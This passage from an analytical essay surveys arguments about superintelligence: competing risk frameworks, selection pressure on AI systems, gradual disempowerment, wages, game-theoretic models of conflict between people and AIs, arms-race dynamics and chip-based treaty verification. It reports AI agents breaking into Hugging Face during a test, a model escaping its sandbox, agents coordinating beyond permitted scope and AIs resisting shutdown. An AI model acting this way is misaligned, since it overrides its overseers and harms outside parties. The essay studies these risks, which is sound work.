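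The attack on Hugging Face is harder to fit into Narayanan and Kapoor's framework. They had written that AI's risks arise when people deploy it rather than when they develop it, but OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test, before any release. Running an agent in a test could count as deployment, but a rule that applied only to products on sale would then come too late. Still, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and both companies fixed the flaws, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would recommend. OpenAI's pause in September, after a model escaped from its sandbox, also resembles what they expect to happen to a system that misbehaves.

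People who think the question is urgent can also point out that AI labs are the first to use their own tools. A hospital takes years to adopt a new tool, but OpenAI's researchers have increased the work they give to agents more than tenfold. Daily life outside the labs could therefore look normal until one of them had built a very capable system.

Much therefore depends on recursive self-improvement. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic warned in June that full recursive self-improvement might make people more likely to lose control of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it would produce superintelligence, because many of the obstacles lie outside the machine. An AI that could redesign itself would still need clinical trials, for example. Their argument is convincing for medicine but less so for writing software or breaking into computers, where a machine can try thousands of approaches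 in a day.

They admit in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) repeated the qualification, telling a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July that the framework was correct unless some such break occurred. Another part of the talk was titled "Why I'm not losing sleep over recursive self-improvement". Some evidence supports him. A researcher interviewed by Der Spiegel (2026) said that AI-written code did not yet amount to recursive self-improvement, because people still decided which part of a program to improve and had to check the results. An August essay that Narayanan and Kapoor list among their work in *At a glance* reports early evidence from two case studies that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. But this evidence concerns current systems, and models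 are improving so quickly that it offers only weak assurance about future ones.

Other critics say slow change is beside the point. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about jobs in 2035, but thinks AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* notes that people turned to mental work when machines took over physical work, and asks what they will turn to when machines do mental work as well. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people will supervise the machines, but this works only as long as people can judge what they are supervising.

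Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim to see beyond that stage. They write that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could sensibly have prepared for factories but not for computers. Their view is therefore mostly about the next few decades and leaves open whether people should eventually let machines surpass them. Their most durable point is that building a machine and relying on it are separate decisions. If a superintelligence existed and people could still contain it, a court or an army could refuse to use it.

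### Who gains from talk of superintelligence

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, observes that the people who warn most loudly about superintelligence are the ones building it. He argues that the warnings let them pose as humanity's "reluctant guardians", a role that requires huge investment, little regulation and very few people making the decisions. Meanwhile the public and its governments pay less attention to people whom AI is already harming, such as warehouse workers with an algorithm directing their every movement.

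Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 458* that slowing AI down would probably be good if it were possible, but that without a coordinated global slowdown, development will go on at "breakneck" speed. O'Sullivan could call this a guardian's excuse, but readers can't infer Clark's motive from the passage, because someone who sincerely believed that stopping alone would achieve nothing would write the same words.

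The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks the builders are mostly sincere, and that this makes them dangerous. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he says that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence or whether one is possible, but that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do along the way. He blames the Hugging Face attack on that attitude, and compares the experiment to sending a fleet of untested self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one would win a navigation contest. If he is right, the builders' belief in superintelligence is a good reason to regulate the labs now, even for people who think superintelligence is a fantasy.

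The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024), in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, objects to the word "superhuman". At a conference in 2023 she asked Yoshua Bengio how a system with no empathy, moral intelligence or capacity for self-reflection could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. She thinks people who hear the word learn to value themselves as slow machines, whether the speaker is excited or afraid. She agrees with Bengio that powerful, unreliable systems are dangerous in defence and critical infrastructure, and that governments urgently need to control them better. So their dispute is less about the danger than about how to describe it, and a machine could take control away from people without being more than human in Vallor's sense.

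One reply to O'Sullivan is that a warning can be both self-serving and true. Many of the people who give this warning also have no AI company to protect. David Krueger, a computer scientist who helped set up a British government institute on AI risk, regards AI as a possible threat to civilisation, according to Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*. The Statement on Superintelligence would forbid what the labs most want to build, so it seems unlikely to serve their interests. Amodei has now asked for binding law, which does not fit the claim that the builders want little regulation, although large labs might gain from rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow.

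O'Sullivan's claim about attention is also hard to prove. He points to President Biden's executive order on AI, which mentioned workers and civil rights but placed its strongest duties on developers of very large models. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and warehouse workers gained nothing from the loss of the rules on large models. This is only one case, but it suggests that governments can neglect both kinds of harm at once. *AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 academic essay, makes the more modest complaint that predictions about artificial general intelligence are more likely to mislead intelligent people than to help the public decide what to do.

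The political objection is still right that machines have owners. Framing the question as a contest between humanity and machines leaves out the company that trains a model, the shareholders who profit and the officials who buy it. Another reader of Kaplan's essay described how responsibility could vanish when a state uses AI for surveillance or war. Engineers would say they only built the system, officials that they relied on its assessment, and operators that they followed orders, and more capable machines would make those excuses easier to believe.

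### Replacing "destroy" with "save"

Kaplan suggests testing the case for a ban by replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" and noting "how much more plausible it seems". AI could help someone design a deadly virus, but it could also help design a vaccine against every such virus. It might also protect people from asteroids, runaway climate change and mass starvation.

The substitution refutes an argument that goes straight from "this machine would be very powerful" to "it would destroy us", because the same power could save us. It does not refute Yudkowsky and Soares, whose argument also depends on the machine's goals. To reverse their argument, Kaplan would have to show that most goals the machine might have would lead it to protect people, which he does not try to do.

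Asking whether superintelligence is more likely to protect humanity or destroy it does not help either, because the answer leaves out how likely humanity is to die out without it. Suppose that chance is 2% this century, and that a superintelligence would have a 95% chance of removing all the other dangers and a 5% chance of killing everyone. Protection is then 19 times as likely as destruction, but building the machine still raises the risk of extinction from 2% to 5%, because humanity would very probably have survived anyway. If the other dangers came to 10%, building it would lower the risk to 5%.

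The vaccine example also leaves out delay. A virus spreads by itself, while people have to test a vaccine, manufacture it and persuade billions of others to take it. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would therefore delay the vaccine much more than the virus.

Kaplan doubts the danger mainly because he thinks computers have no goals of their own. Writing the day after the Hugging Face story broke, he pointed out that OpenAI had switched off safeguards and asked for advanced attacks, and that the model had then finished its task and reported back instead of escaping. But Yudkowsky's argument does not require a machine that wants freedom. Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* quotes him comparing the danger to builders who destroy an ant heap while putting up a skyscraper, though they have nothing against the ants. A model that attacks an outside company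 to do well on a test is a small example of the same thing.

Kaplan also argues that self-improvement must stop somewhere. A programmer can cut the time a browser takes to fetch a page from ten seconds to one, and then to a tenth of a second, but never below zero. That is true, but the browser is still a hundred times faster than it was. A limit on machine ability would be reassuring only if it lay near the human level, and he gives no reason to think it does.

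The test does show that people who want a ban must count the lives that AI could save as well as those it could end. Kaplan gives the example of road accidents, which kill more than a million people a year. He thinks self-driving cars could reduce those deaths by 80% to 90%, but most proposals to ban superintelligence would still allow these cars.

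## Would more intelligent machines displace people?

Most of the positions described so far depend on predictions. Sutton expects machines to gain the world's resources regardless of what anyone wants, Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to kill everyone, and Kaplan sees little reason to expect harm.

Displacement can mean losing work or losing control, and one can happen without the other. Pensioners do no paid work but still vote and spend money, while people living under a dictator may have jobs but no say in how they are governed. Machines might take control by force, but people could also lose it through ordinary competition, without any machine intending it.

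### Selection

Butler applied Darwin's theory to machines in 1863. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes the modern version of the argument. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, starts from three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out:

- Variation: individuals differ in their traits.
- Inheritance, which Hendrycks calls retention: each generation resembles the one before.
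- Differential success: some variants spread faster than others.

AI systems meet the three conditions for natural selection: variation, inheritance and differences in success. Companies train different models, and customers adapt them to different jobs. Developers reuse data and designs from one model to the next, and rivals copy whatever works. Successful models gain more users and imitators. The machines do not need offspring, because inheritance requires only that later versions resemble earlier ones.

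Hendrycks imagines that some companies tell their agents never to break the law, while others tell them only not to get caught. Agents of the second kind have more options, so they will sometimes earn more. If they start as 1% of all agents and their numbers grow 10% faster than the others' in each generation, they will make up half of all agents after about 48 generations. That would take more than a thousand years in a human population, but only 12 years with four new versions a year.

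By the same arithmetic, agents that broke the law would gradually disappear if customers avoided them enough to make them spread 10% more slowly. Lewontin's conditions therefore show that selection will happen, but not which traits it will favour. One of Hendrycks's own examples suggests that selection can favour safety. He describes how Microsoft's Internet Explorer died out after it gained a reputation for being slow, unstable and insecure.

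Darwin distinguished natural selection from selection by breeders, and the market for AI looks more like breeding. Dogs are friendlier than wolves because people kept the friendly ones. But breeders who selected bulldogs for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe. AI buyers can also select for traits they don't want, especially ones they can't see. Hendrycks points out that an AI can spread by merely seeming useful, or by becoming so entangled in a company's operations that nobody dares to switch it off.

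Buyers also have little reason to reject a product that harms someone else. An insecure browser hurts its user, whereas an agent that secretly breaks the law may enrich its owner while harming a stranger. Hendrycks compares this to successful companies that pollute. Governments have reduced pollution by making polluters pay, and they could do the same with AI agents if they can detect the harm.

His best historical evidence is that developers have repeatedly given up some understanding of their systems in exchange for performance, and the market has rewarded them for it. Engineers could inspect the explicit rules by which Deep Blue chose its chess moves. Twenty years later, AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, and nobody could read its reasoning in the same way. Language models then developed abilities their makers had not predicted.

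Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AIs will be "selfish", meaning they will behave in ways that help them spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. But as long as people decide which agents to copy, an agent can also spread by serving people well. His conclusion is more convincing for a time when AIs design and choose their own successors, because people would no longer make that decision.

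De Garis expected such machines to experiment with their own aims, although a machine that cared about people would have a reason not to. If the machines that experimented improved faster, one that refused might fall behind. But a machine may be able to improve the skills it needs to compete without changing its aims. Present training methods cannot guarantee that its aims would stay the same, because training adjusts the same internal numbers for both skills and aims. A careful machine might then have to choose between falling behind and risking its values, unless careful machines were strong enough from the start to restrain the reckless ones.

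### Gorillas

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* compares humanity's prospects with the situation of gorillas. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their fate now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. Bostrom argues that humanity's fate might likewise depend on machines if they became more intelligent than people.

The comparison shows that strength doesn't protect a species from a more intelligent one. Like the builders in Yudkowsky's ant-heap example, people have killed many gorillas without hating them, mostly by clearing forests and hunting for meat. The comparison also shows that a species that depends on a more intelligent one can still survive. The number of mountain gorillas has grown from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than a thousand now because people decided to protect them, though the gorillas had no say in that decision.

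The comparison with gorillas fails because gorillas did not design us. According to Campanella (2024), the ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the human line "by pure chance" about ten million years ago. People can choose what machines will want, test them first or decline to build them, while the gorillas' ancestors could do none of this with humans. Bostrom makes the same point when he writes that "we get to make the first move". The size of this advantage depends on alignment, since developers who cannot reliably choose a machine's aims have only part of it.

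People also took a long time to turn their intelligence into power over gorillas. Their brains were roughly the same 100,000 years ago as they are today, but they were little threat to gorillas until they had farms, guns and roads. A person alone in a forest without tools is still no match for a gorilla. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that power comes from knowledge and tools more than from brains. But machines would not need 100,000 years to catch up, because they can learn from human writing and use tools that people have already built.

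So the gorillas' fate shows what people would risk if machines gained the kind of power people have now, whether machines seized it or people handed it over. It does not show how likely a takeover is.

### Gradual loss

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people might hand over power without meaning to. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well both because people control them directly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because they need people to do the work. A government that starved its population would soon have no soldiers or taxpayers. This need for people is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

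If machines did the work better and more cheaply, workers would lose the wages that give them influence as consumers, and strikes would no longer give them leverage. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Those companies could also use their profits to influence elections and public opinion in order to resist attempts to protect human jobs.

About 60% of American national income has gone to workers for more than a century. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and pays 60 in wages, and AI then increases production to 1,000. If the workers' share falls to 10%, they receive 100 units and are richer than before, but have a much smaller share of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. If the share falls to 3%, workers receive only 30 units and are poorer than before. Rising land and energy prices could make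 them poorer still, until they struggled to meet basic needs, which the researchers call absolute disempowerment.

Machines could displace people even if every AI obeyed its owner. A company that makes 1% of all sales saves its whole wage bill by replacing its staff, but loses only about 1% of what those workers can no longer spend. Every company therefore has a reason to replace its staff, even if all companies would be better off with customers who had jobs. People may also stop training for work they expect machines to take over. If students avoid medicine for that reason, hospitals will run short of doctors and have to rely on machines sooner.

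*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which many AI systems together push people out of viable jobs until they cannot afford to survive. No single machine or event causes the harm, so fixing one machine would not prevent it. Much of the remedy would be managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met.

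Oil states give some idea of what happens when a government does not depend on taxing its citizens' work. Several Gulf monarchies pay their citizens generously but allow them little political power. Norway also grew rich from oil and is still a democracy, but it was already one when it found the oil. This suggests that institutions can outlast the dependence that helped create them if they are strong enough beforehand. The comparison is imperfect because even an oil state needs people as soldiers, police and nurses.

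Most people could lose power without humanity as a whole losing it. If AIs obeyed their owners, the shareholders of AI companies would still control enormous resources. Most people might fare very badly under those owners, as people have under others many times in history. Machines would displace humanity only if the owners lost control too. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen because AI would work too fast, and on too large a scale, for anyone to supervise it closely.

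*Why do we need social singularity* (2026), an academic critique, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume technical progress would continue uninterrupted while people lost power. The objection is useful because millions of unemployed voters might elect a government that taxed or restricted AI long before machines could operate without human help. But an interruption would save people only if they used the time to secure their position, and companies would still want to replace workers when progress resumed.

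### Trade and wages

Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on human work losing most of its value. Economists often reply with the principle of comparative advantage, which says that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at everything. Suppose a machine and a person can each produce the following in an hour:

| | Designs | or inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 200 |
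| Person | 1 | 10 |

The machine is 100 times as good as the person at designing and 20 times as good at inspecting. But each inspection takes the machine as long as making half a design, and takes the person only as long as making a tenth of one. Suppose the person does inspections for the machine's owner in exchange for 0.3 designs each. In an hour, the person does ten inspections and receives three designs, instead of the one they could have made alone. The owner gives three designs for inspections that would have taken the machine as long as making five, so each side gains two designs.

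The person's wage can still be very low, because nobody will pay more for the inspections than it would cost to have a machine do them. The machine takes three minutes to do the ten inspections a person does in an hour. If machine time costs $40 an hour, the person can earn at most $2 an hour, or $20 in a ten-hour day. If machine time falls to $2 an hour, the person can earn at most $1 a day. The person would still be better off inspecting than designing, and both sides would still gain from the trade, but in most places nobody could live on the wage.

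If machines had so much valuable work to do that an hour of their time cost $4,000, a person who took 20 hours to do what a machine does in one could charge up to $200 an hour. Human wages therefore depend partly on how scarce machine time is. Companies can make it less scarce by copying software instantly and building more chips to run it, which is a reason to doubt that wages would stay high forever.

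Matthew Barnett sets out the wider problem in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). He uses a standard economic model in which output depends on technology, labour, capital and land. With exponents chosen for illustration,

output = A × labour^0.6 × capital^0.3 × land^0.1,

where A stands for the level of technology. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, and that amount falls as labour becomes more plentiful. If AI increased the supply of labour tenfold and nothing else changed, wages would fall by 60%. If capital also grew tenfold, they would fall by 21%, because the amount of land would stay the same.

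Better technology could outweigh this. A rise of 26% in A would make up for the second fall, and Barnett thinks wages may well rise for many years after AI can do every job. But he doubts that technology can improve for ever. At 1% a year, productivity would grow by a factor of about 10¹²⁹ in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slowed, scarce land and energy would push wages down. Without AI, wages cannot stay below the cost of food for long, because workers would starve and labour would become scarce. Wages could stay that low if machines needed less energy than people.

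In January 2025 Barnett guessed that human wages had a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. He gives no calculation for these figures. He stresses that low wages need not mean poverty, since people could live on dividends or government payments.

His model supports that last point more strongly than he mentions. When labour and capital both grow tenfold, total output rises almost eightfold, and so does the rent on land. People who owned even a little land or a few shares might gain much more than they lost in wages. In this model, the people in danger are those whose only income is wages.

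Some jobs may survive because customers want a human to do them. *On comparative advantage and AGI* gives sport, entertainment and companionship as examples, but adds that no law of economics guarantees that there will be enough of these jobs or that they will pay well. A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, notes that about a billion people in Africa already cannot afford a healthy diet, even though the world is full of opportunities for trade.

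### What happened to the horses

The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Horses must still have had a comparative advantage over tractors in something, but their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

For decades after the first railways opened, the number of horses rose, because horses still carried people and goods to and from the stations. Demand for horses fell once motor vehicles could make those short journeys too. Machines could likewise raise the demand for human work for a long time and then reduce it sharply.

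Unlike horses, whose owners decided whether to breed them, people can learn new trades, own property and vote. Much of the economy also exists to give people what they want, which was never true of horses. These differences make it much less likely that people would die out as workhorses did. But only the ability to learn new trades protects wages directly, and it would help little if machines could learn every new trade faster.

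In a simple model from a comment on the LessWrong page *Learning more from horse employment history*, people keep their jobs at a living wage if technology that makes workers more productive improves quickly enough compared with technology that replaces them. If the first improves by 2% a year and the second by 10%, the second doubles relative to the first about every nine years, and human labour eventually becomes obsolete. Deliberate policy could help people keep up, according to the comment.

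### Could law keep the peace?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the lawyer Salib and the philosopher Goldstein propose using trade to prevent a war between people and machines. They consider AIs that are about as capable as people but have different goals, and suggest letting these AIs make contracts, own property and sue. They do not ask whether the AIs are conscious, because the proposal is meant to protect people.

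Under present law, AIs are property. A company that finds its AI pursuing the wrong goal will want to switch it off or retrain it, and the AI has a reason to stop that happening. Salib and Goldstein represent this with a table of payoffs, in which "attack" includes switching an AI off and "ignore" means leaving the other side alone:

| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
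| **AIs ignore** | AIs 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people attack, the AIs do better by fighting back, because they get 1,000 instead of nothing. If people leave them alone, the AIs still do better by attacking, because they get 5,000 instead of 3,000. People face the same choice. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, where each side's best choice leaves both worse off. Threatening the AIs with punishment would not help, because they already expect to be switched off.

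A right not to be deleted might not help either. People could offer to exploit AIs without destroying them, but the AIs would prefer this to war only if they got more than 1,000, and people would prefer it to leaving the AIs alone only if they kept more than 3,000. Both conditions can be met if there is 5,000 to share, but not if the winner of a one-sided attack gets only 3,999. Whether the scheme works therefore depends on numbers that nobody knows.

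Contracts could increase the total that humans and AIs have to share. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own goals. Salib and Goldstein suppose that each such exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained just over 5,000, more than it could have gained by attacking. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small bargains, and the prospect of more gives both sides a reason to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein note that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have traditionally traded with each other have had less violence between the two groups.

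Their numbers don't support their claim that trade would make cooperation the dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the other side does. A side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by trading. Contracts would make peace worth having, but war would remain possible if each side distrusted the other.

The model also leaves out impatience. If each exchange counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001, or 3,000, which is less than an attack. Salib and Goldstein write that such discounting would generally just mean more exchanges were needed, but at this rate no number would be enough. If each exchange counts for only 0.01% less, the series is worth 30,000, far more than an attack. The lower rate may be more realistic with billions of bargains in prospect, at least while both sides have something to offer.

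Suppose machines become much stronger and can do human jobs so cheaply that each exchange with humans is worth only 0.03 to them. At the same discount of 0.01%, all future trade is worth 300 to the machines, while an attack they are sure to win is still worth thousands. Comparative advantage guarantees that trade is worth something, but peace requires it to be worth more than everything the machines could take. The same problem arises with wages, which may be above zero but still too low to live on.

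Salib and Goldstein concede that their scheme would give people no safety if human labour lost its value. They think labour may keep its value until long after machines surpass people, because machine time could become so valuable that AIs would rather pay people to do the lesser jobs. The earlier example of the $4,000 machine is similar.

The expectation of a shift in power could also cause conflict before the shift happened. Salib and Goldstein describe the "Thucydides trap", in which the stronger side attacks early because it expects its rival to overtake it. They argue that contract rights avoid the trap because both sides gain from trade, but note that this peaceful outcome requires a game with no fixed end. If both sides could foresee roughly when machines would stop needing people, people would have the same reason as de Garis's Terrans to strike first.

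More intelligent machines might displace people if they no longer needed human labour but still wanted the land and energy that people owned. The history of the North American fur trade suggests how this could happen. European traders relied on Native American hunters for furs and on Native nations as allies, which gave those nations some bargaining power. Later settlers wanted land more than furs, and treaties that recognised Native property did little to protect it.

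A society can protect people whose work it does not need. Pensioners, for example, keep their savings partly because everyone else relies on the same property laws. If AIs with different goals traded with one another, they might hesitate to seize human property for fear of losing their own next. This would protect humans only if the AIs believed property rights covered everyone. They could instead protect only one another's property, as many slave societies protected the property of free people.

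Giving AIs property rights could reduce the risk of war but worsen gradual disempowerment. AIs that could keep their earnings would own a growing share of the economy and be harder to switch off. Salib and Goldstein answer that fines could deter AIs with something to lose, as they deter companies. This works while human courts are strong enough to collect them.

### The evidence from 2026

In 2026, groups of AI agents acted together outside the scope their developers had permitted. This supports Salib and Goldstein's decision to treat many AIs as a single player, because it shows that separate agents can coordinate without being told to. The behavior also fits Hendrycks's concern about traits that nobody wanted, since breaking rules can be a way to score well in training. It is not evidence of a plan to displace people. The companies could still stop the agents, which could not have withstood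 serious opposition.

The companies' responses suggest that competition does not decide everything. Salib and Goldstein report that Anthropic announced a model called Mythos in April but judged it too dangerous to release to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In both this case and OpenAI's September pause, people selected against a dangerous ability or behaviour, as breeders can. But OpenAI's complaint about the cost of pausing reflects the pressure that Hendrycks describes, and two examples do not show how long companies can resist it.

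The evidence about work is also mixed. Low American unemployment suggests that AI has not displaced workers on a large scale, and OpenAI's researchers still supply most of the main ideas although they now hand much of their work to agents. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, but so would someone who thinks people are like horses in the early railway age, still in demand because the machines could not yet do the whole job.

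Workers' share of national income would be a better early sign of which comparison is right than unemployment, which could stay low for years under either one. If that share fell steadily from 60% while the economy grew quickly, people would be losing economic power even if nearly all of them still had jobs.

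## Could a ban or a limit hold among rivals?

A government that expected smarter-than-human machines to displace people might still build them for fear that a rival would do so first. De Garis thought military rivalry would defeat any ban unless a world government enforced it. Whether he was right depends a good deal on how dangerous the rivals believe the machines are.

### Two kinds of race

Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to race to superintelligence or hold back, and each scores outcomes from 0 to 100. Winning with the machine under control is worth 100, and losing to a rival that keeps control of its machine is worth 20. If both hold back, life goes on much as before, which is worth 60. If the winner loses control of its machine, both get 0. A state that races alone is sure to win, and if both race, they have equal chances of winning.

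With a 10% chance that the winner loses control, the average scores are as follows, with A's first:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 60, 60 | 18, 90 |
| **A races** | 90, 18 | 54, 54 |

A does better by racing whether B races or holds back, and the same is true of B. So both race and get 54 each, although they would have got 60 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one Salib and Goldstein describe between people and machines.

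With a 70% chance of losing control, the scores change:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 60, 60 | 6, 30 |
| **A races** | 30, 6 | 18, 18 |

If B races, A still does best by racing too. But if B holds back, A now gets 60 by holding back too and only 30 by racing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together, but each will go after a hare if they doubt the others will cooperate. Restraint can last in this game because neither side gains by racing while the other holds back.

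The states want the same things in both tables, and only the risk differs. If winning is worth W and mutual restraint is worth R, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when the risk rises above 1 − R/W, which is 40% here. The threshold would be lower for a state that cared less about winning.

Even in a stag hunt, each side needs some trust that the other will hold back. If the risk is 70%, A should hold back when it sees at least a 29% chance that B will too. If the risk is 50%, that chance must be at least 67%.

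Both governments also have to believe in the danger. If A puts the risk at 10% and B puts it at 70%, A will race no matter what B does. B can see this, so it races too, even though it thinks the race will probably end in disaster.

### The Manhattan Trap

Some American strategists want a crash programme to build superintelligence, like the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs. They say it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, so the United States must get it before China does. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that superintelligence would give this advantage, but argue that this makes racing to build it extremely dangerous.

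An advantage that large would have to appear suddenly, because otherwise rivals could catch up or intervene. But a sudden leap in ability would leave the least time to learn how to control the machine. To be decisive, the machine would have to overcome other countries' nuclear deterrents, so China and Russia would have reason to attack American data centres before it was finished. Secrecy would not solve this, because rival governments could keep pace if their spies got in and might attack if they didn't. Even if none of this went wrong, whoever controlled the machine would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens, perhaps enough for a coup.

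Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. In one of their examples, the United States is 90% sure that it could control a superintelligence, and thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. The example treats Chinese dominance as equally bad for the United States as extinction. Building therefore carries a 10% risk of the worst outcome, compared with 20% for holding back, so the United States builds. If an agreement cut the chance of China building a superintelligence to below 10%, the United States would do better to hold back.

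The result depends heavily on treating Chinese dominance and extinction as equally bad. Suppose Americans thought Chinese dominance was a quarter as bad as extinction, and China was 90% likely to keep control. Holding back would then be as bad as a 6.5% chance of extinction, and the United States should hold back even without an agreement. The physicist Arthur Compton, whom Katzke and Futerman quote, held a stronger version of this view. He said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity with the first atomic test.

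Their argument works well against people who want to race only for safety's sake. It has less force against a government that wants dominance for its own sake or thinks the danger is small, because that government is still in a prisoner's dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

### How much safety rivals give up

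Rivals can choose how careful to be as well as whether to race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model this choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each of n teams has a random ability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of ability minus safety wins the race. Its machine succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Teams also have a level of enmity, e. At e = 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

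Suppose no team knows how able anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each such gain is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The two effects balance when

s = μ/(e × n).

More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A larger μ means that ability matters more, so teams gain less by skimping on safety. The table gives the risk of disaster when μ = 1, calculated from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*.

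| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own ability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's ability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

The percentages depend on an invented scale, so only the pattern matters. The race is always safest when teams know nobody's ability, not even their own, a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows it is weak takes bigger risks, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind. Extra teams usually add danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters a great deal, because a weak, reckless team is then less likely to win. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1% with five.

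Treaty inspectors might make a race more dangerous if they told each side how far the other had got and then failed to stop the race. They could avoid this by reporting only whether each state was keeping to the limit. Among less hostile rivals, however, full openness is safer than the usual situation, in which each team knows mainly about its own progress.

### Counting chips

An AI treaty would have to control something that inspectors can find. The most promising candidate is the specialised chips that developers use to train large models.

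The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft describes its numerical limits as guesses that need further study, and suggests that governments could settle such details separately, as each country does with nuclear inspectors. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrows from the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons.

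Chips are a good place to start because a developer would need thousands of them to break a limit on training quickly. Suppose a treaty forbids training runs of more than 10²⁵ calculations. An Nvidia H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and developers might get 40% of that in practice. A hundred such chips would need about eight years to reach the limit, and 10,000 would need 29 days. A site with 10,000 chips uses roughly as much electricity as 10,000 homes, so it is hard to hide, though it might be possible inside a large factory.

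Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could register each chip as it left the factory and later check that it was where its owner claimed. But developers have already bought millions. If there were 5 million in the world and inspectors traced 99% of them, the missing 50,000 would be enough for five forbidden training runs at once. Iraq worked secretly on nuclear weapons in the 1980s while international inspectors were visiting the sites it had declared.

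Inspectors would also have to know what the chips were doing, because the same data centre can train a new model or answer customers' questions. One method is to make operators keep a record of the chips' calculations and have inspectors repeat a random sample. If an operator had to falsify 300 entries to cheat and inspectors checked 1% of the record, they would catch at least one false entry about 95% of the time. States would have to let foreigners examine some of their most valuable secrets, or build checking equipment that both sides trusted.

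Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and to be separate from the economy. That was a reasonable guess in 2024, but in 2026 the companies closest to superintelligence sell their best models to the public and use the same models for research. Inspectors would therefore find it much harder to tell forbidden work from ordinary business.

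A limit on training would not cover everything either. A company could run 100,000 copies of a permitted model as researchers, and the definition of superintelligence includes groups of machines. The treaty would therefore also need to limit how models are used.

### Better algorithms

Better training methods need fewer chips to produce the same result. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a job that once took 10,000 chips would take about ten after a decade. Inspectors could not find every group of ten chips in the world.

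Governments could lower the limit each year, but they would eventually have to restrict computers that ordinary laboratories use. They could instead forbid research into better methods. A draft treaty quoted in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) appears to do this, since it bars countries from activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence. But such research is much harder to detect than a data centre because a few mathematicians can do it in an office, so a government would have to watch people instead of buildings.

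Large experiments help researchers discover which ideas work, so a limit on chips would slow the search for better methods. It would probably not stop the search, particularly if AI starts finding better methods itself, as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI fears. A treaty based on chips could therefore give alignment researchers years, perhaps decades, of extra time. That might be enough for supporters of a conditional prohibition, but a permanent ban would require some way to control knowledge, as Joy recognised in 2000.

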